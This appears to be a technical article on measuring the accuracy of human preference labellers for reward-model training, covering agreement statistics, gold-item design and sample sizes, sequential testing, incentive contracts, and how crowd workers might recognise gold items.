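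Quadratic weights are nevertheless the usual choice in preference data. Wang and colleagues chose them for *HelpSteer2* because a disagreement between 0 and 4 should count far more than one between 0 and 1. Agreement values vary widely depending on how outliers are treated. The 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* comes from filtered labels. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), a study of where labellers disagree, examined collections that keep such cases and found 0.389 for preferences derived from HelpSteer2 ratings and 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four people judge each pair of responses.

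Kappa also falls when answers bunch together, because the penalty expected by chance shrinks. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kappa is 0.857 for the multilingual items and 0.897 for the coding items, but the multilingual labels also cluster more closely around the middle of the scale. If the individual labels spread about as widely as the merged ones, the average squared gap between two labellers is roughly 0.83 on the multilingual items and 0.76 on the coding items, a smaller difference than the kappas imply. Because the spread of answers affects kappa, a developer should compare labellers' kappas only when the labellers have answered similar gold items.

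Unlike the beta score, kappa has no prior to stabilise it when a labeller has answered few gold items. A bootstrap partly makes up for this. The developer repeatedly draws a random sample from the labeller's gold answers, allowing repeats, then recomputes the score each time and measures how much it varies. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, do this 100 times for each labeller and rank people by the lower end of the 95% interval. Even the bootstrap is unreliable with very few answers, because if a labeller has only two and both are perfect, every draw gives a perfect score.

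### When a near miss reverses the preference

A penalty based only on distance can miss the most important kind of error on a preference scale, which is choosing the wrong response. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* scale runs from −3 to 3. If the gold answer is 1, "Response 2 is slightly better", the answers −1 and 3 are both two points away and earn the same credit. But a labeller who answers −1 has preferred the other response, rather than just overstating the right preference, and a reward model trained only on which response was chosen would learn the wrong preference from that label.

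Because the scale has no zero, −1 and 1 are neighbouring options. If a developer numbers the six options from 1 to 6 and penalises answers by their distance from the correct one, reversing a slight preference (−1 instead of 1) gets half the penalty of exaggerating it (3 instead of 1). Wang and colleagues use −1 against 1 as an example of a small disagreement. Yet if three people answer −1, 1 and 1, the average rounds to 0, and the researchers leave such items out when they train the reward model.

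The simplest fix is to score only the direction of the rating. Another is to penalise errors in both direction and distance, for example by making half the penalty depend on each.

| Penalty | Gold 1, answer −1 | Gold 1, answer 3 | Gold 3, answer −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, −3 to 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Linear, options numbered 1 to 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Direction only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half direction, half distance | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 |

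The mixed penalty gets the order right, but the half-and-half split is arbitrary, and the result is again an average credit that can't be read as a probability. Two separate scores seem better: a direction score over all gold items, and a strength score over the items where the labeller got the direction right. Every answer to the direction question is right or wrong, so the beta formula is exact and the log-odds weights work. Separate scores also handle cautious guessing, because someone who always answers 1 has a direction score near 0.5 if the developer randomises the sides, which gives their vote a weight near zero.

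A reasonable objection to penalising every reversal in full is that "slightly better" is close to a tie, so two careful people may easily fall on opposite sides of it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) checked this on HelpSteer3 data by withholding one labeller's judgement and comparing it with the others'. The more strongly the others preferred a response, the more often that labeller preferred it too. *Diverging Preferences* likewise does not count a pair as diverging when everyone who judged it reported a tie or a slight preference. Reversing a gold 1 is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than reversing a gold 3, though both put a wrong direction into the training data. A developer can allow for this by keeping separate direction scores for weak and strong gold preferences, if there are enough gold items of each kind.

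How much an exaggerated answer matters depends on whether training uses the strength labels at all. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, propose a way to use them. They turn each label into a number z, the share of the population that would prefer response A. "Better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. The loss for a pair is

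−z log P(A > B) − (1 − z) log P(B > A)

which is lowest when the reward model predicts a probability of exactly z. At z = 0.75 the best gap between the two scores is ln 3, or about 1.1 points. At z = 1 the formula is the ordinary loss, which always rewards a wider gap.

These shares also suggest a less arbitrary way to measure the distance between ratings. When the gold answer is "slightly better", "slightly worse" is 0.5 away and "better" is 0.25 away, so a reversal carries twice the penalty of an exaggeration. Liu and colleagues would go further and tell labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that response. That gives the steps a definite size, but it changes the question from what the labeller prefers to what they think others prefer.

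In their experiments, finer labels helped most on unfamiliar material. A small Llama model trained on two-way labels reached 76.7% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Three levels raised this to 80.2% and five to 81.0%. A small Gemma model went from 82.4% with two levels to 85.8% with either three or five. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, five levels gained less than half a percentage point over two.

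However, the graded labels were simulated. A larger reward model estimated each share, and the researchers drew labels designed to be correct on average. Human labellers may exaggerate or hedge as a group, and collecting more labels from the same group won't average out that bias. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, answers from one vendor's labellers peaked near −2 and 2, while the other vendor's clustered around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect a difference in training, although the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier.

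### A constant lean is easier to fix than noise

Hana rates everything one point too high. Ivan is also off by one point every time, but half his ratings are too high and half too low. Each earns a linear credit of 0.83 per item. Hana's ratings are far more useful, because a developer can recover the experts' answers by subtracting 1 from each, except at the top of the scale, where Hana gives a 7 to items the experts rated either 6 or 7.

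To tell the two apart, the developer keeps the sign of each gap:

average squared gap = lean² + noise

The lean is the average of (answer − gold), and the noise is the variance of those gaps. Ivan's lean is 0 and his noise is 1. Omar's lean is 0.14 and his average squared gap is 1.71, so almost all of his error is noise and correcting for his lean would barely help. The developer should estimate the lean on some gold items and compute the penalty on others, because a correction always appears to help on the answers used to estimate it.

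A lean sometimes does no harm even without a correction. If Hana rates two responses separately and a developer compares her ratings, the extra point in each rating cancels out. On a direct preference scale, a lean matters because it means favouring one side of the screen. The average label in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is −0.003, so its labellers as a group have no noticeable lean to either side. Individual leans in opposite directions would cancel out in that average, so finding them would require checking each labeller.

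Raykar and Yu also point out, in *Annotation models for crowdsourced ordinal data*, that two labellers may see the same differences between items but give different ratings because they draw the line between one rating and the next in different places. Subtracting the same amount from all of a labeller's ratings can't correct this. With enough gold items, a developer could replace each rating with the average gold answer for the items to which the labeller gave that rating. If the gold items that a strict labeller rates 4 have an average expert rating of 5.2, each 4 from that labeller becomes 5.2.

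### Models that go beyond a fixed penalty

All the distance penalties so far, except those based on population shares, treat every step on the scale as equally large. Raykar and Yu reject that assumption. They argue that ratings express only an order, so the gap between 5 and 3 may not be comparable with the gap between 3 and 1, and even averaging ratings is a mistake. The HelpSteer3 test in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* supports the order of the strength labels but doesn't establish that they are equally spaced.

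Raykar and Yu offer a score that needs only the order. They assume that each item has one of two true labels, such as a malignant or benign lesion, and that the rating expresses how strongly the labeller leans towards one of them. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that the labeller gives a higher rating to a random malignant case than to a random benign one, with ties counting as half. Their score is

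(2 × AUC − 1)²

A labeller whose ratings are unrelated to the truth has an AUC of 0.5 and scores 0, whether they click at random or always choose the middle. A perfect labeller scores 1. In a simulation with 500 items and 30 labellers, the method ranked all ten random labellers at the bottom.

For preference labels, the two true labels would be "Response 1 is better" and "Response 2 is better". Squaring gives a perfectly reversed labeller the same score as a perfect one, which Raykar and Yu intend, because a developer can flip reversed labels back. The score also doesn't depend on where a labeller's ratings are centred. Someone who answers 1 whenever Response 1 is better and 3 whenever Response 2 is better would score a perfect 1, yet their labels as recorded favour Response 2 every time. A developer who uses this score therefore also has to check the direction score.

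Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, instead model how a labeller produces a rating. Each item has a true value on a continuous scale. The labeller perceives that value with some error and rounds what they perceive to the nearest whole number. Labellers differ in precision, and the model can also allow some items to be harder than others. Suppose the true value is 3 on a 5-point scale and the labeller's error has a standard deviation of 1. They answer 3 about 38% of the time, 2 or 4 about 24% each, and 1 or 5 about 6% each. The model therefore treats small errors as more likely than large ones, without anyone having to choose a penalty.

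The model also allows for inattentive labellers by giving each person their own probability of choosing a rating at random. It could therefore attribute Grace's two reversals to random answers and still treat her other ratings as precise, whereas a quadratic penalty lets the two reversals dominate her record. The model still treats the steps between ratings as equal, because the boundaries between them are fixed and the same for everyone. Lakshminarayanan and Teh left out personal boundaries because the model can't determine the scale of the true values without known answers, a problem that gold items would largely solve.

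They tested the model on about 40,000 ratings of how relevant web pages were to searches on Yandex, a search engine, and compared its estimates with in-house experts' ratings. The model's mean squared error was 0.653, against 0.699 for the plain average of the ratings and 0.866 for the majority vote. Its correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.667, barely above the plain average's 0.664. On a second dataset with a 3-point scale, the model did worse than the plain average on both measures until it allowed for difficult items. A confusion-matrix model, which ignores the order of the ratings, also correlated slightly better with the experts there. The new model's advantage was clearest when the researchers added up to nine fake random ratings per item, which made the simple averages and votes much less accurate, while the new model's accuracy held up. A project with mostly careful labellers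 may therefore gain little from such an elaborate model. The plain average also did well enough to suggest that treating the steps between ratings as equal is often a tolerable approximation in practice.

Some labels don't lie on a scale. When labellers write translations or draw boxes around objects, two people almost never give identical answers, so exact matching would mark nearly everyone wrong. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (Braylan, Marabella and colleagues, 2023) starts from a distance measure suited to each task and models the distances between labels instead of the labels themselves. The method can also learn from gold answers, which helps most when each labeller has done little work.

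The same idea would work for the InstructGPT labellers' rankings of nine responses. A developer could count how many of the 36 pairs of responses a labeller ordered differently from the experts and divide by 36. Swapping two neighbouring responses would give a penalty of 1/36, and a random ranking would give an average penalty of 0.5.

### What researchers have tried

No published study appears to have tested a beta score with distance-weighted penalties on AI preference data. Several have tried parts of it.

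*WorkerRep* (Bhatia et al., 2020) describes a reputation system for freelance work in which peers rate each submission's quality and completeness from 1 to 100. A reviewer's credit falls linearly with distance from the consensus, so a reviewer who is off by 10 points on quality and 20 on completeness earns 85 out of 100. Reviewers far enough from the average count as outliers and lose reputation. The penalty is a fixed fraction of the credit they would have earned, so the outliers closest to the consensus lose the most, which is presumably a mistake. The system uses no gold items or beta distribution, and the experiments measured only the cost of running it on a blockchain.

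*E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on emotions in images and other media, uses a beta distribution, Beta(10, 2), as the prior for each labeller's reliability. The prior has a mean of 0.83. Labellers compare pairs of items, and there are no gold items, so a labeller's estimated reliability rises when their answers fit the scores that the model infers from everyone's comparisons. *E³mo-Bench* describes the result as a model estimate, not an independent measure of accuracy.

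*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work on real preference data. They first reduce every judgement to a preference for one response, a preference for the other, or a tie, so a strong preference and a slight one count the same and there is no distance left to penalise. They then estimate each labeller's reliability, again without gold items, and use it to choose and weight the training pairs. Most of the labellers with very low scores had judged too few pairs for a stable estimate, a problem that a beta prior would help with.

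One of their two datasets, MultiPref, looks well suited to a first test of the combined method. It has 10,461 comparisons from 227 identifiable labellers, some of them domain experts, and records whether each preference is slight or significant. Researchers could use the experts' labels as provisional gold answers and check whether distance-weighted scores predict a labeller's agreement with experts on new items better than plain direction scores do.

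## Which items can serve as gold, and how many are needed?

All the scores described so far depend on the gold answers being correct and the gold items being a fair sample of a labeller's work. Whoever chooses the items has to balance these two requirements, because an item with a near-certain answer is usually easier than a typical one.

### Building a gold set

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI builds gold sets for judging AI answers about the news. Forum AI uses this gold to calibrate automated judges rather than human labellers, but the experts do much the same work in either case.

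The team collects candidate prompts from forums and social media, adds prompts that experts write to test known weaknesses, and fills the gaps with synthetic ones. It interviews senior experts about how they judge responses and turns their reasoning into written standards. A largely separate pool of experts then applies the standards without seeing one another's labels. The team measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and aims for at least 0.67. If agreement is lower, senior experts look for ambiguities in the standards and revise them. A senior expert also settles individual disagreements.

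On held-out items, two experts reached an alpha of 0.83 when sorting cited sources into six types, 0.72 when judging whether a response was politically neutral, and only 0.65 when judging which way a response leaned. If two answers are equally common, two experts would reach an alpha of 0.67 if each were independently wrong about 9% of the time. A set that only just meets the 0.67 threshold therefore still needs adjudication.

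When experts disagree in ways that rewording can't fix, Forum AI asks a larger group and, if necessary, takes a majority vote. Every item therefore gets a single answer, which Goldfarb and colleagues list as a limitation because it hides real ambiguity. This would be a worse problem in a gold set for labellers, because a labeller could lose reputation for agreeing with a minority of the experts.

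Other teams remove unclear items. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) excludes tied pairs and brings in a third annotator when two disagree widely. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark for when a model should apply a user's remembered preferences, keeps an item only if all three annotators agree. For example, it drops cases where some annotators find an unusual formatting style readable and others find it out of place in a formal message.

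Removal can eliminate many candidates. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of AI judges, had three annotators label 478 pairs and kept 342. At that rate, a developer who wants 300 gold items needs about 420 candidates, or 1,260 expert judgements if three experts label each one.

The extra judgements do remove errors. Suppose each expert is wrong on 10% of two-option items, and their mistakes are independent.

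| Rule | Items kept | Wrong gold answers |
|---|---|---|
| One expert decides | 100% | 10% |
| Two experts must agree | 82% | 1.2% |
| Majority of three | 100% | 2.8% |
| Three must agree | 73% | 0.1% |

These gains disappear if the experts copy one another or all miss the same problem, as the five labellers did with the crash in the Python example. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on continual learning in frontier models, recommends that experts label independently before any discussion, then reconcile only selected cases. It also recommends checking the draft guidelines against a checklist first, so that experts don't spend time finding gaps in the instructions.

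A gold set also needs updating. Forum AI aims to keep 65% of its test prompts fixed so that results stay comparable over time, and replaces the rest as the news changes. A labelling project could likewise keep part of its gold set fixed and replace items whose facts are out of date or that labellers have learned to recognise.

### Which preference items work best?

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a developer who can't see how much effort a labeller makes and has to infer it from a sample of answers. They use the model to derive two criteria for choosing gold items.

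Gold items should have highly certain answers. If careful people split evenly on an item, their answers to it can't be told apart from random guesses. Gold items should also have the same format and distribution as ordinary items, so that labellers behave the same way on both.

To find such items cheaply, they use a reward model and turn its prediction for each pair, P(A > B), into a measure of certainty:

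certainty = 2 × |P(A > B) − 1/2|

The model's certainty about each item ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The developer takes the items with the highest certainty, and experts can then filter them further.

As a check, Liu, Cai and colleagues compared a reward model's predictions with the recorded preferences in six datasets, one of which had ratings from GPT-4 rather than people. On most of the datasets, the model matched over 90% of the preferences for the tenth of items where it was most certain. A 90% match rate could mean that up to one in ten of the model's answers is wrong, though some of the mismatches will be mistakes in the recorded labels.

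They then ran an experiment with 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs from a safety dataset. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks were real gold items, the two pairs for which the reward model's confidence was highest. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Survey researchers call this an instructed manipulation check.

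The researchers compared people who passed both checks with people who failed at least one, using their accuracy on the other seven pairs.

| Type of check | Passed both | Failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold items | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold separated the groups better, as expected from the second criterion. An added instruction is easy to spot, and following it requires no judgement about the responses. In one check, people were instructed to select a response explaining how to upset an ex on social media, although the task was to choose the safer response. Braylan and colleagues also argue that a labeller can easily pass attention checks and still do the real task badly.

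However, the evidence is weak. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and with so few people answering seven items each, chance would typically move that difference by at least 5 points. The experiment suggests at most that real gold sorts people better, not that it makes them work harder. Two items also give little information about any one person, since someone who clicks at random gets both right a quarter of the time. For actual use, Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred gold items.

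### The trouble with easy items

Gold items should resemble ordinary work, but the items with the most certain answers are easier, even if their format is identical. Suppose two labellers both get 98% of easy items right, but on hard items one gets 85% right and the other 60%. If half of the ordinary work is hard, their overall accuracy is 91.5% and 79%, yet both score 98% on a gold set of easy items.

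The Prolific experiment can't show how large this problem is, because the researchers also limited the seven other pairs to ones with fairly clear answers. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence from another task. People drew boxes around every face in an image, and their accuracy fell steadily as the number of faces rose. A gold set of images with one or two faces would have overstated how well those people handled crowds. The effort a preference item requires can't be measured by a simple count, but a long response with a subtle error plausibly takes more effort to judge, much as an image with more faces does to label.

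Selecting gold items by a reward model's confidence makes this worse. Human labels are most useful where the model's predictions are uncertain or wrong, and a labeller's score on high-confidence items may be a poor guide to their accuracy there.

Better hard gold comes from items whose answers experts can establish by doing more work than a labeller normally would, such as running the code, checking the citation or solving the equation. Experts can be certain of the answer to the Python pair, even though five of the seven labellers got it wrong. Contested items are different, because more checking wouldn't produce agreement on them. A developer can keep separate scores for easy and hard gold, and weight them by how common each kind is in ordinary work. This takes more expert time, and each score rests on fewer answers.

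Keeping only items that all the experts agree on also makes a gold set easier. Experts are more likely to agree on obvious items, so this rule removes hard items along with ambiguous ones. Before dropping an item, the developer could ask the experts to explain their answers, and keep the item if one expert can show that another made a mistake.

### When the gold answer is wrong

Let p be the labeller's true accuracy and e the share of gold answers that are wrong. On items with two options, a labeller matches a wrong gold answer only by making a mistake. If the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the experts',

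measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

When one gold answer in ten is wrong, a labeller who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, with 81% from correct answers to good items and 1% from wrong answers that match bad gold. A perfect labeller scores 90%, and someone who guesses still scores 50%. Wrong gold answers move measured accuracy towards 50%, and the best labellers lose the most. To score 80%, a labeller would need to be right 87.5% of the time.

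If the developer knows e, rearranging the formula gives the true accuracy:

p = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

One way to estimate e is to have other experts relabel a sample of the gold. But the correction assumes that labellers and experts make unrelated mistakes. A labeller who gets 10% of items wrong would have a measured accuracy of 100% if the experts got exactly the same items wrong, but 80% if the experts got a different 10% wrong. If the experts favour polished but faulty answers, labellers who do the same would get inflated scores, and no formula based only on e would reveal it.

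Gold answers can be wrong when they are inferred from a different task. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues at IBM asked labellers which of two arguments on the same side of a debate most people would prefer. At least a fifth of each person's judgements were on test questions. At first, the researchers inferred the answers to these from separate ratings of single arguments, using pairs whose scores were at least 0.6 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. But when labellers compared arguments directly, the majority chose the higher-scoring one in only 84.3% of pairs with a gap above 0.5. If the test questions were no better than that, a labeller who was right 90% of the time would have scored about 77% on them.

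In later rounds, the researchers took test questions from pairs on which at least 90% of labellers agreed. They also let labellers contest test questions, and they disabled the faulty ones during the task. A developer can look for faulty items without waiting for complaints. If people who do well on the rest of the gold keep missing one item, experts should recheck it. If its answer was wrong, the developer should recompute everyone's score without it. Agreement among labellers can't replace this expert check, because labellers can make the same mistake.

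### How many gold answers does each labeller need?

Even error-free gold items give a noisy measurement of a labeller's accuracy. Suppose a developer wants to keep labellers who are right 80% of the time and turn away those who are right 60% of the time. With 20 gold items and a pass mark of 14, about 9% of the first group would fail and about 25% of the second would pass. Longer tests with the same 70% pass mark misclassify fewer labellers.

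| Gold items | Pass mark | 80% labeller fails | 60% labeller passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 12% | 38% |
| 20 | 14 | 9% | 25% |
| 50 | 35 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.6% | 2.5% |

Raising the pass mark screens out more weak labellers but also rejects more good ones. At a pass mark of 15 out of 20, the weaker labeller passes about 13% of the time, but the stronger one fails about 20% of the time.

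The share of failing labellers who are weak depends on the mix of people taking the test. Suppose 900 of 1,000 labellers are right 80% of the time and the other 100 are right 60% of the time. On the 20-item test, about 78 of the better labellers and about 75 of the weaker ones fail, so dismissing everyone who fails would remove more good labellers than poor ones. If each gold answer also has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, the better labellers fail about 25% of the time instead of 9%.

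These calculations assume that labellers don't adapt to the test. In the model by Liu, Cai and colleagues, labellers who can earn a bonus reduce their effort until they barely expect to pass, which keeps the result uncertain even on a long test. Quadrupling the number of gold items then cuts the variance of the pass-or-fail outcome by only slightly more than half.

### The square-root rule

Every gold item a labeller answers takes the place of an ordinary one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013), in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for people who estimate quantities, such as prices. Each person answers ℓ items, of which k are gold. In their simplest model, each person has a constant lean plus random noise. A two-stage method estimates the lean from the gold items alone, subtracts it from the person's other answers, and averages the corrected answers. The average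 squared error on ordinary items is then proportional to

(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Adding gold items shrinks the numerator by improving the estimate of the labeler's lean, but it also shrinks the denominator by leaving fewer answers to average. The error is lowest when the number of gold items, k, is close to √ℓ, where ℓ is the total number of answers. For 100 answers, this rule of thumb gives 10 gold items, and the exact optimum is 9. Using too many gold items raises the error much less than using almost none. With 20, the error is about 8% higher than at the optimum, and with only one it is about 65% higher.

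The best number of gold items is about √(2ℓ) if labellers differ only in how noisy they are, and about √(3ℓ) if they also differ in bias, where ℓ is the number of answers. For 100 answers, that is 14 and 17 gold items. Both formulas are approximations for large numbers of labels.

Joint estimation also uses the ordinary items to assess labellers, which changes how many gold items are needed. If Hana's ratings are consistently a point above everyone else's on the same items, she probably rates too high, even though nobody knows the right answers. The method estimates every labeller's bias and the unknown answers together, so gold is needed mainly to show whether the whole group rates too high or too low. In the simplest model, with as many labellers as ordinary items, the best number of gold items per labeller is about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of answers each labeller gives and n is the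 number of ordinary items. If each labeller gives 100 answers, this is 5 gold items when n is 400 and 1 when n is 10,000.

Whether the joint method needs fewer gold items depends on whether its model of the labellers is right. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated biased labellers, then used a model that assumed they were unbiased. The joint method needed almost half of each person's answers to be on gold items, and it still produced larger errors than the two-stage method, whose best number of gold items stayed close to the predicted number.

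They also tested the simplest model on students' estimates of the prices of 80 household items and on forecasts of point differences in 245 American football games. The predicted optimal number of gold items fitted the football data well. On the price data, the best number was higher than predicted, but using the predicted number reduced accuracy only slightly.

Preference labels are choices rather than quantities, so the exact formulas don't carry over. In a reply published with the NeurIPS reviews of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, the researchers say they expect the square-root pattern to hold for discrete labels too, with a constant that depends on the model. One reviewer objected that the analysis assumes everyone does the same amount of work, whereas on most crowdsourcing projects a few people do most of it. A few people also did most of the work on the Anthropic project.

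If a developer applies the rule to each person separately, people who label more items see a smaller share of gold ones. Someone who labels 25 items would see about 5 gold ones (20%), and someone who labels 2,000 would see about 45 (just over 2%). At a flat 20%, the second person would see 400. But the rule minimises error in the final labels and isn't designed to judge individuals fairly. Five gold items may be enough to improve an average, but they are far too few to justify dismissing anyone. A developer who plans to dismiss people based on their scores should use the pass-mark calculations instead.

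### Stopping when the answer is clear

Giving every labeller the same number of gold items wastes effort on people whose ability is soon obvious. In sequential testing, the developer checks the evidence after each answer and stops once it is strong enough. The standard version, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two hypotheses, for instance that the labeller is right 80% or 60% of the time. A correct answer multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. A wrong answer multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 1/2.

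To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, the developer starts the ratio at 1, passes the labeller when it reaches 19, and fails them when it falls to 1/19. A labeller who starts with eleven correct answers in a row passes, and one who starts with five wrong answers in a row fails. Labellers who are 80% or 60% accurate need roughly 30 gold answers on average, whereas a fixed test needs about 50 for similar error rates. Labellers in between take longer, so a developer usually limits the number of gold items. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) develops tests of this kind with and without a maximum length, and suggests extending them to classify whether examinees have mastered a skill.

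The limits of 19 and 1/19 allow for repeated checking, but an ordinary pass mark doesn't. Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, report that the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower by default made 20% of items gold and required a running accuracy of 80%. A labeller whose true accuracy is exactly 80% will almost certainly fall below that mark if the checks go on long enough. Bragg and colleagues also found that projects chose their settings with little justification. Three projects that used crowd workers to extract relationships from text had gold shares of 13%, 20% and 30%, and pass marks of 67%, 80% and 85%.

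Bragg and colleagues replace these fixed settings with a program that decides, after each answer, whether to give the labeller a gold item or an ordinary one, or to replace the labeller. The program assumes that labellers are either skilled or unskilled and that any of them may start guessing. It tests labellers less often once they seem dependable, but still gives them some tests in case they start guessing. The developer sets the required accuracy, which determines the penalty for a wrong label. If the target is 80%, one wrong label cancels out four right ones.

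In experiments that included data from real workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the program's reward was up to 111% higher than that of common fixed policies. Reward here means the value of right labels minus the penalty for wrong ones and the cost of collecting the answers. The tasks had only two possible answers, with known gold. The approach still suits preference labelling, where a project may have both newcomers of unknown ability and veterans who have answered hundreds of gold items.

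## Can labellers game the gold items?

A labeller who earns a fixed amount per comparison makes the most per hour by reading as little as possible. The developer can't see how carefully anyone reads, so it has to base extra pay for careful work on a signal, such as how often the labeller matches the gold answers. Labellers may then find ways to improve the signal without taking more care.

### Paying for care

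Economists study this problem with principal-agent models, in which one party pays another for work it can't observe directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies one to preference labelling. The labeller chooses a level of care, η, which is the share of items they read properly. They report their real preference on those items and toss a coin on the rest. Care takes effort, and each equal increase in η takes at least as much extra effort as the one before.

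Instead of inserting gold items, Liu, Wang and colleagues consider two other checks. An expert can label a random sample of the finished items again, or the developer can show the labeller some items twice. Either way, the developer counts how often the two answers match:

P(match) = (1 + cη) / 2

A labeller who always tosses a coin matches half the time. The number c determines how much full care raises that rate. For expert checks, c is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(pₑ − 1/2), where p is the probability that a careful labeller prefers the first response and pₑ is the same probability for the expert. If both are 0.7 on every pair, c is only 0.16, and full care raises the match rate from 50% to 58%. For repeated items, c is close to 1 if careful labellers rarely change their minds.

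Expert checks on ordinary items therefore need large samples. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked items to separate fully careful labellers from less careful ones reasonably well. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that could mean checking several hundred of them each week. A developer with that much expert time could have the experts do the labelling instead.

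Repeated items look much better in this model, partly because careless people in it choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response would make the same choice every time without reading either response. Gold items can catch this shortcut if the shorter response is better in half of them. The formula also applies to gold items, with c close to 1 if their answers are nearly certain.

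Liu, Cai and colleagues include that certainty in their criteria for gold items, but they model carelessness differently. In their version of the Bradley-Terry formula, low commitment shrinks the gap between the two responses' scores, so a half-hearted labeller still gets obvious pairs right but makes more mistakes on close ones. If the gap is 4 points, halving it lowers the chance of picking the better response from 98% to 88%, whereas tossing a coin on half the items would lower it to 74%. If the gap is 10 points, the half-hearted labeller is still right more than 99% of the time. If people save effort this way, very obvious gold items will rarely reveal it.

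### A payment example

Elena could earn $100 elsewhere in the time it takes to label a batch. If she reads a share η of the items properly, her effort costs her the equivalent of $25η². Each extra percentage point she reads properly is worth 40 cents to the developer. The best share is 80%, because at that point reading one more percentage point would also cost her 40 cents. Her effort then costs $16 and produces $32 of value.

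If the developer pays a flat $100, Elena has no reason to read anything. A linear contract pays her for each gold item she matches. If she doesn't mind risk, Liu, Wang and colleagues' formula for the total amount that should depend on the checks is

β = 2E′(η*) / c

where E′(η*) is the rate at which her effort cost rises at the target level of care. Here it is $40, and with gold items c is 1, so β is $80. With ten gold items, the developer pays $8 per match on top of a base of $44. At 80% care, Elena matches nine on average and earns $116, or $100 after her effort. Guessing would earn her $84, and full care would leave her with $99.

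If the developer used expert checks with c = 0.16 instead, β would rise to $500. She would earn $50 for each match out of ten, and the base would have to be −$166 to keep her average pay at $116. Few people would accept a job in which they start out owing money. The standard deviation of her pay would also be about $78, compared with $8 under the gold contract.

A common alternative is a bonus for reaching a pass mark. To get 80% care with a pass mark of eight out of ten, the developer could pay a base of about $73 and a bonus of $46. Elena would earn the bonus 93% of the time, and the standard deviation of her pay would be $12. A pass mark of nine can backfire. At 80% care, a bonus of about $21 would then just compensate Elena for taking slightly more care, but she would do better to read almost nothing and hope to pass by luck.

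Most people dislike unpredictable pay, so the developer must compensate them for it. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how much the developer loses by not observing care directly. With n checks, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n under the best linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under the best bonus. No contract improves on the 1/n rate. Quadrupling the checks cuts the loss to about a quarter under the linear contract but only to slightly less than half under the bonus.

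The loss also depends on how informative each check is, measured by c²/(1 − c²η²). At Elena's level of care, one gold item is as informative as about 107 expert checks with c = 0.16.

These rates apply to large numbers of checks, so they don't show which contract is better when there are only ten. They also depend on labellers being able to adjust their care by any amount. If labellers could choose only among a few fixed levels, the loss under a bonus would shrink exponentially as checks are added. Liu, Wang and colleagues illustrate the results with numerical calculations rather than by paying labellers under different contracts.

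### When labellers recognise the gold

Gold items are expensive, so developers reuse them with many labellers, while an ordinary comparison goes to only a few. That difference can reveal which items are gold. Suppose 100 labellers answer 200 items each, including 20 gold items from a pool of 50. If five people see each ordinary item, 40 see each gold one.

If ten labellers compare the items they have seen, any item that at least four of them share is almost certainly gold. On average they would identify 31 of the 50 gold items and wrongly flag about one ordinary item out of 3,600. Someone who answered the identified items correctly and guessed on the rest would match about 81% of the gold answers, enough to meet an 80% standard.

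Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, built a system that exploits the limited size of a gold set. Workers install a browser plug-in that shares information through a server, and the system flags questions that are likely to be gold. The attack still worked against several forms of randomisation and automatic generation of gold questions. In tests with data from a popular crowdsourcing platform, workers who used the system spent more time on the flagged questions but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work rose.

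That result suggests that recognising gold items does not necessarily ruin a labeller's other work. But people who join such a scheme to save effort have more reason to neglect ordinary items than people who just see the flags. Even if labellers don't neglect ordinary items, spending extra time on gold items makes their scores a less reliable guide to their ordinary work.

In the example, a pool of 400 gold items would remove the difference in exposure, because five people would see each one. At the removal rate in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, building the pool would take about 1,680 expert judgements. Labellers might still notice that gold items are easier than the rest. The developer could instead have experts check a sample of items with clear answers after the work is finished. That keeps c high, and labellers can't recognise the checked items while they work because the developer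 hasn't chosen them yet.

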